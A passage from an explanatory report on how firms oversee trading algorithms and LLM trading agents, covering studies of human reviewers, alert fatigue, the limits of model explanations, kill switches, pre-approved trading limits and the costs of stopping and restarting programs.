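| Share of fraud that analysts declined | 49% | 49% |
| Share of transactions sent to a senior colleague | 5.9% | 2.2% |

The score made the analysts faster and helped them approve more honest customers, but it didn't help them catch more fraud. They also asked for a second opinion less than half as often. This saves the retailer money because senior reviews are expensive. The same change could be dangerous on a trading desk, where one missed fault can cost millions. Only three analysts took part, and they always worked without the score first, so practice may explain some of the extra speed.

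Second opinions seem to matter a lot in trading. Leaver and Reader (2016), in *Human factors in financial trading*, collected 750 incident reports from staff at an energy trading firm, covering about 1% of its trades. Reporting was voluntary, so the true incident rate may be higher. Slips and memory lapses, such as typing an extra zero, played a part in 61% of the reported incidents. In the most serious ones, the most common problems were poor teamwork and staff not understanding what was going on. Reader (2018), in *Near misses in financial trading*, looked at 1,000 errors that staff had caught in time. Teamwork helped to catch 65% of them. A firm that automates a desk and leaves one person to watch 50 programs removes most of the colleagues who might have pointed out that something looked odd.

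It is unclear how much of this applies to someone watching algorithms. Professional traders know their markets and have money and careers at stake, which should make them more careful than online workers. But an overseer might see one serious fault in several years, whereas fraud made up 15% of transactions in the retailer's review queue. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

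People's behaviour also changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky, who at first followed a risk-scoring tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their old habits. A test of overseers in the first month of a new system may therefore be a poor predictor of what they will do a year later.

### Too many alerts

Rare faults also make it hard to design good alerts. Suppose software checks 200 programs once a minute through a 390-minute trading day, for a total of 78,000 checks. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, staff get about 78 false alerts a day. With one real fault every 20 trading days, they get about 1,560 false alerts for each real one. At three minutes per alert, reviewing them takes one person almost four hours a day, and that person soon learns that nearly every alert should be closed.

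Most of the research on this problem, known as alert fatigue, comes from medicine. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49–96% of computer warnings about drug safety. Many of those overrides were correct, because the warnings were trivial. In a 2017 study of 112 primary-care clinicians by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. The study didn't assign the number of reminders at random, so sicker patients and busier visits may explain part of the fall.

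Comparable figures for trading don't seem to exist. The closest evidence is an FCA finding, given without numbers, that a few staff at some firms had to deal with a great many market-abuse alerts. The FCA also reports that alerts often stayed open longer at firms without a formal procedure for investigating them. Unlike doctors, traders can often change their own alert settings, which could reduce alert fatigue but might also hide faults.

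In the example with 200 programs, cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would leave about 16 false alerts for each real fault, which a person can reasonably investigate. Raising every threshold would achieve this, but staff would learn of real faults later, so it is usually better to combine signals, such as a fast-growing position and an unusual number of orders. Software can also group the alerts that one fault sets off and rank the groups by how soon the loss could reach the firm's limit. A program that might lose $5 million in four minutes would then rank above one that might lose $20 million by next week.

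### Explain the model, or watch what it does?

An overseer who gets an alert may want to know why the program is behaving as it is. People in the industry disagree about how much effort firms should put into finding out.

FMSB argues that explaining complex models will run into practical limits, because as models take on broader tasks, it may become impossible to trace an output to particular inputs. It therefore recommends that firms concentrate on whether the outputs are good, and on controls outside the model that limit the damage when they aren't. A price collar, for example, works whether or not anyone understands the order it rejects. FMSB adds that the more autonomy a model has, the more independent of it these controls need to be.

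The industry has an interest in this conclusion, because explaining models is expensive. *AI in Markets* (Lambert, 2026) reports that David Shelton, a head of electronic trading at Bank of America, chaired the working group behind the review, and that the group plans to develop good-practice guidance on the subject. But the argument is sound for fast decisions. Nobody can read an explanation in the 30 seconds before a loss reaches $5 million, and the overseer can stop a program that is buying too much without knowing why it is doing so.

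Monitoring outputs works less well when results are noisy or slow. AXA Rosenberg's optimizer ignored industry risk for about two years, and the firm could blame the poor results on the market. A breakdown of its risk estimate by source would have shown industries contributing almost nothing, which an analyst would have found strange. A list of the inputs that most influence a forecast can reveal that a model meant to trade at 3 p.m. is using the closing price. Someone who checked only the model's backtest would probably approve it.

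Explanations also matter when somebody has to justify a decision. In one FMSB example, a dealer's AI reads notes about clients and gives one of them a worse price. If the client complains, the dealer may not know why the price changed, and an unfair pattern is hard to spot from the prices alone.

Explanations don't always help reviewers make better decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested three common methods that list the inputs with the most influence on a fraud score. With these lists, analysts took 58–67 seconds per decision instead of 51, and their decisions were no better. But they felt better informed, and said they were sure of their decision 27–36% of the time, compared with 24% with only the score. Lists of meaningless inputs, such as the seconds on the transaction's timestamp, led to about equally good decisions.

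An earlier experiment with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), found that explanations improved accuracy. But half of its transactions were fraudulent, it treated every mistake as equally costly, and the analysts couldn't refer a case to anyone. The later study changed all three conditions to match the real job, and the benefit disappeared.

*Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note by Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), reports a much larger experiment on people who challenge decisions about themselves. In it, 8,860 British adults saw five invented credit decisions, three of them wrong. Some saw only a list of the data available to the algorithm. Others also saw which factors mattered most and the exact rule the algorithm had applied.

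| What was wrong with the decision | Spotted by people who saw the list of data | Spotted by people who also saw the factors and the rule |
|---|---|---|
| It used incorrect data about the applicant | 92% | 93% |
| It relied too much on one factor | 77% | 59% |
| It ignored relevant factors | 51% | 31% |

People who saw the rule were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, but they were worse at it. The researchers suggest that the participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule, not whether the rule made sense. A compliance officer with a long checklist could make the same mistake. The participants were ordinary consumers and the algorithm was a simple decision tree, so the size of the effect may be quite different for professional model validators.

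The evidence supports using explanations in validation and investigation, where specialists have hours or days and can test whether an explanation is true. A live monitoring screen should mainly show positions, orders, losses and limits. Before adding explanations there, a firm should test whether its own staff catch more planted faults with them than without.

### What an overseer needs

The overseer could be a risk manager or an operations team that watches the programs during trading hours. The table lists what they need and a test for each item, because a control that exists only in a policy document may not work when it is needed.

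| What the overseer needs | Failure it addresses | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A list of live algorithms with owners and limits | Nobody knows which program is sending the orders, or whom to call | Pick a recent order at random and time how long staff take to name its program, owner and off switch |
| Exposure figures from an independent source | The program has miscounted its own position | In a test system, hide some completed trades from the program and see whether the risk screen still counts them |
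| Few alerts, ranked by urgency | Staff miss the real fault among false ones | Plant simulated faults without warning, and record how many staff catch and how quickly |
| A record of every change | An untested or unauthorised version is running | Make a harmless unapproved change and see how long it takes for someone to find it |
| Logs that allow a decision to be replayed | The firm can't find the cause, so the fault comes back | Ask someone outside the team to reconstruct a random trade from three months ago |
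| Authority to stop trading without the desk's consent | The overseer sees the problem but waits for permission | Run a drill in which the head of the desk objects or can't be reached |
| Rehearsed shutdowns | The switch fails, or nobody remembers how to use it | Time the drill from the first alert until the exchange confirms that no orders are open |

The list of algorithms is only useful if it is complete. A firm can ask its exchanges and brokers to list every connection that sends orders in its name, then check that each one belongs to a program on the list. The list should also name a deputy for each owner. In its 2025 review, the FCA found some inventories that didn't say who had permission to operate each algorithm, which an overseer would need to know immediately if trading went wrong.

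The exchange's drop copies are a good independent source of trades for calculating exposure. The prices should come from a different supplier than the trading program's, or one wrong price will make the overseer's figures and the program's wrong in the same way. The screen should show both gross and net positions, and the age of every number.

Planting faults for staff to find is the best protection against complacent monitoring. Airports insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans, which makes targets less rare and shows managers how many the screeners miss. Firms can also have a second reviewer recheck a random sample of closed alerts, as the FCA saw some doing. If the reviewer often disagrees with the decision to close them, the staff probably have too many alerts to read properly.

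The change record has to cover more than code. ESMA expects firms to timestamp, approve and record every material change, including a switch to a new data feed. For an LLM agent, the record should also include its instructions, its tools and the exact model version, which the supplier may replace. Staff may wrongly class a big change as minor, so some firms in the FCA's review had a process for finding changes that should have gone through full approval.

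Replaying a decision means recovering what the program knew and did at the time. FMSB says validators should at least confirm that a model gives the same output under the same conditions. Many LLM agents can't meet that standard, so their logs need to include the text the model received, its answer, the replies from its tools and the limits in force. Accurate clocks are also important, because if two systems' clocks differ by a second, an investigator may not be able to tell whether an order came before or after the headline that supposedly caused it.

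Authority to stop a program is of little use if overseers expect to be punished for using it. Suppose a false stop costs $50,000 in missed trades, and a real fault loses $10 million a minute. Waiting one more minute for confirmation makes sense only if the chance of a real fault is below about 0.5%. The overseer should therefore stop the program on weak evidence, even though nearly all of those stops may prove unnecessary. If the fault would lose only $100,000 a minute, the threshold rises to about 33%. A firm can write down such thresholds in advance and judge its staff by whether they followed them, whatever the outcome.

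A drill tests whether people can use the kill switch and measures the response time in the formula at the start of this section. Without drills, that time tends to be an optimistic guess. The firm should hold some drills at awkward moments, such as during a shift change, and record the slowest times as well as the average.

### Can a person approve every trade?

People cannot review every order from a fast program in time. The fraud analysts took 51 seconds per decision with the help of a score. At that speed, one person could review about 450 orders in a trading day of six and a half hours. Keeping up with a program that sends seven orders a second would take about 360 people working at once. Prices would also move during each review. In 51 seconds, a $10 share with a daily volatility of 2% typically moves by almost a cent, about half the spread in the earlier order book.

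LLM agents trade more slowly, so approving their trades is more realistic. At the pace of the DX laboratory's first system, each agent would need about three approvals in a trading day, so one reviewer could handle nearly 150 agents if their trades arrived evenly. But in a single hour, 1,544 of the laboratory's vaults made purchases that would have taken one reviewer 22 hours to approve. Approval works worst when many agents act together, which is also when an overseer most needs to step in.

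Reviewers who have enough time may still add little. The German bankers' final say didn't make the AI's advice measurably more accurate. Yet when Yang and colleagues offered the recommendations to customers at the bank, the customers followed the bankers' version more closely than the AI's own, although each version was right about seven of the ten loans. A label such as "approved by a human" can make people trust advice more even when the review hasn't improved it. A firm can test its reviewers by slipping obviously bad orders into the queue and counting how many they reject.

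Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, has also doubted that people can approve every action of an AI agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three forms of oversight. A person can be "in the loop" and approve each decision, "on the loop" and step in when something looks wrong, or "over the loop" and set goals and review overall results. According to the same paper, researchers designed these forms of oversight for systems that give a person one output at a time. A trading agent takes many steps, and 100 small purchases that each look sensible can add up to a position nobody would have approved.

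A person has to approve the limits on a fast agent's trading. An overseer might allow an agent to trade 50 named stocks today, hold at most $2 million of them, lose at most $20,000 and send no more than ten orders a minute. Code outside the agent enforces these limits, and the permission expires at the close unless someone renews it. A person decides on anything outside the limits, such as an unfamiliar type of contract or a request to borrow. If these exceptions reach 200 a day, the limits are wrong or the agent isn't ready to trade by itself.

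The firm also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. For an order that opens a new position, the safe default is usually to do nothing. For one that closes a losing position or completes a hedge, waiting may be riskier, so the firm could let the order go ahead within a tight price limit.

### What stopping costs

In the earlier kill-switch example, stopping a program left a $10 million position in one share unhedged. If the share's daily volatility is 1%, that position has a 1% chance of losing more than about $91,000 in the next hour. That loss is small compared with the $10 million a minute that a fault can lose, so the overseer should stop the program first and deal with the missing hedge afterwards.

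The comparison changes for a large dealer that relies on a program to hedge $1 billion of positions. If the hedging stops completely, the dealer has about a 10% chance of losing more than $5 million within an hour. The unhedged positions could just as easily gain, but a firm that can't bear a $5 million loss shouldn't take that chance to fix a fault that costs $1,000 a minute. It would do better to block new client trades, leave the hedging program running and have someone check its orders. If the hedging program is faulty, the desk needs another way to hedge, such as an index future that a trader can sell by phoning a broker. Staff should practise this in advance, and the broker needs to agree to it beforehand.

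A stop can also hurt other people, as it did when dealers stopped quoting in the 2010 Flash Crash. A broker that disconnects a customer's agent may leave the customer with a leveraged position and no program to manage it. Platforms therefore have good reason to offer several kinds of stop, including one that blocks only orders that increase risk, and to show which positions each would leave open.

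Restarting is less urgent than stopping, so it can have stricter rules. Before a program trades again, someone outside the trading desk should confirm that the firm knows what went wrong, that its record of its positions matches the exchange's, and that the fix has passed a test. The program can then restart with a much lower position limit for the first hour. The desk will probably object to the cost of missed trades, and it may be right about that cost, but the firm has time to discuss it while the program is stopped.
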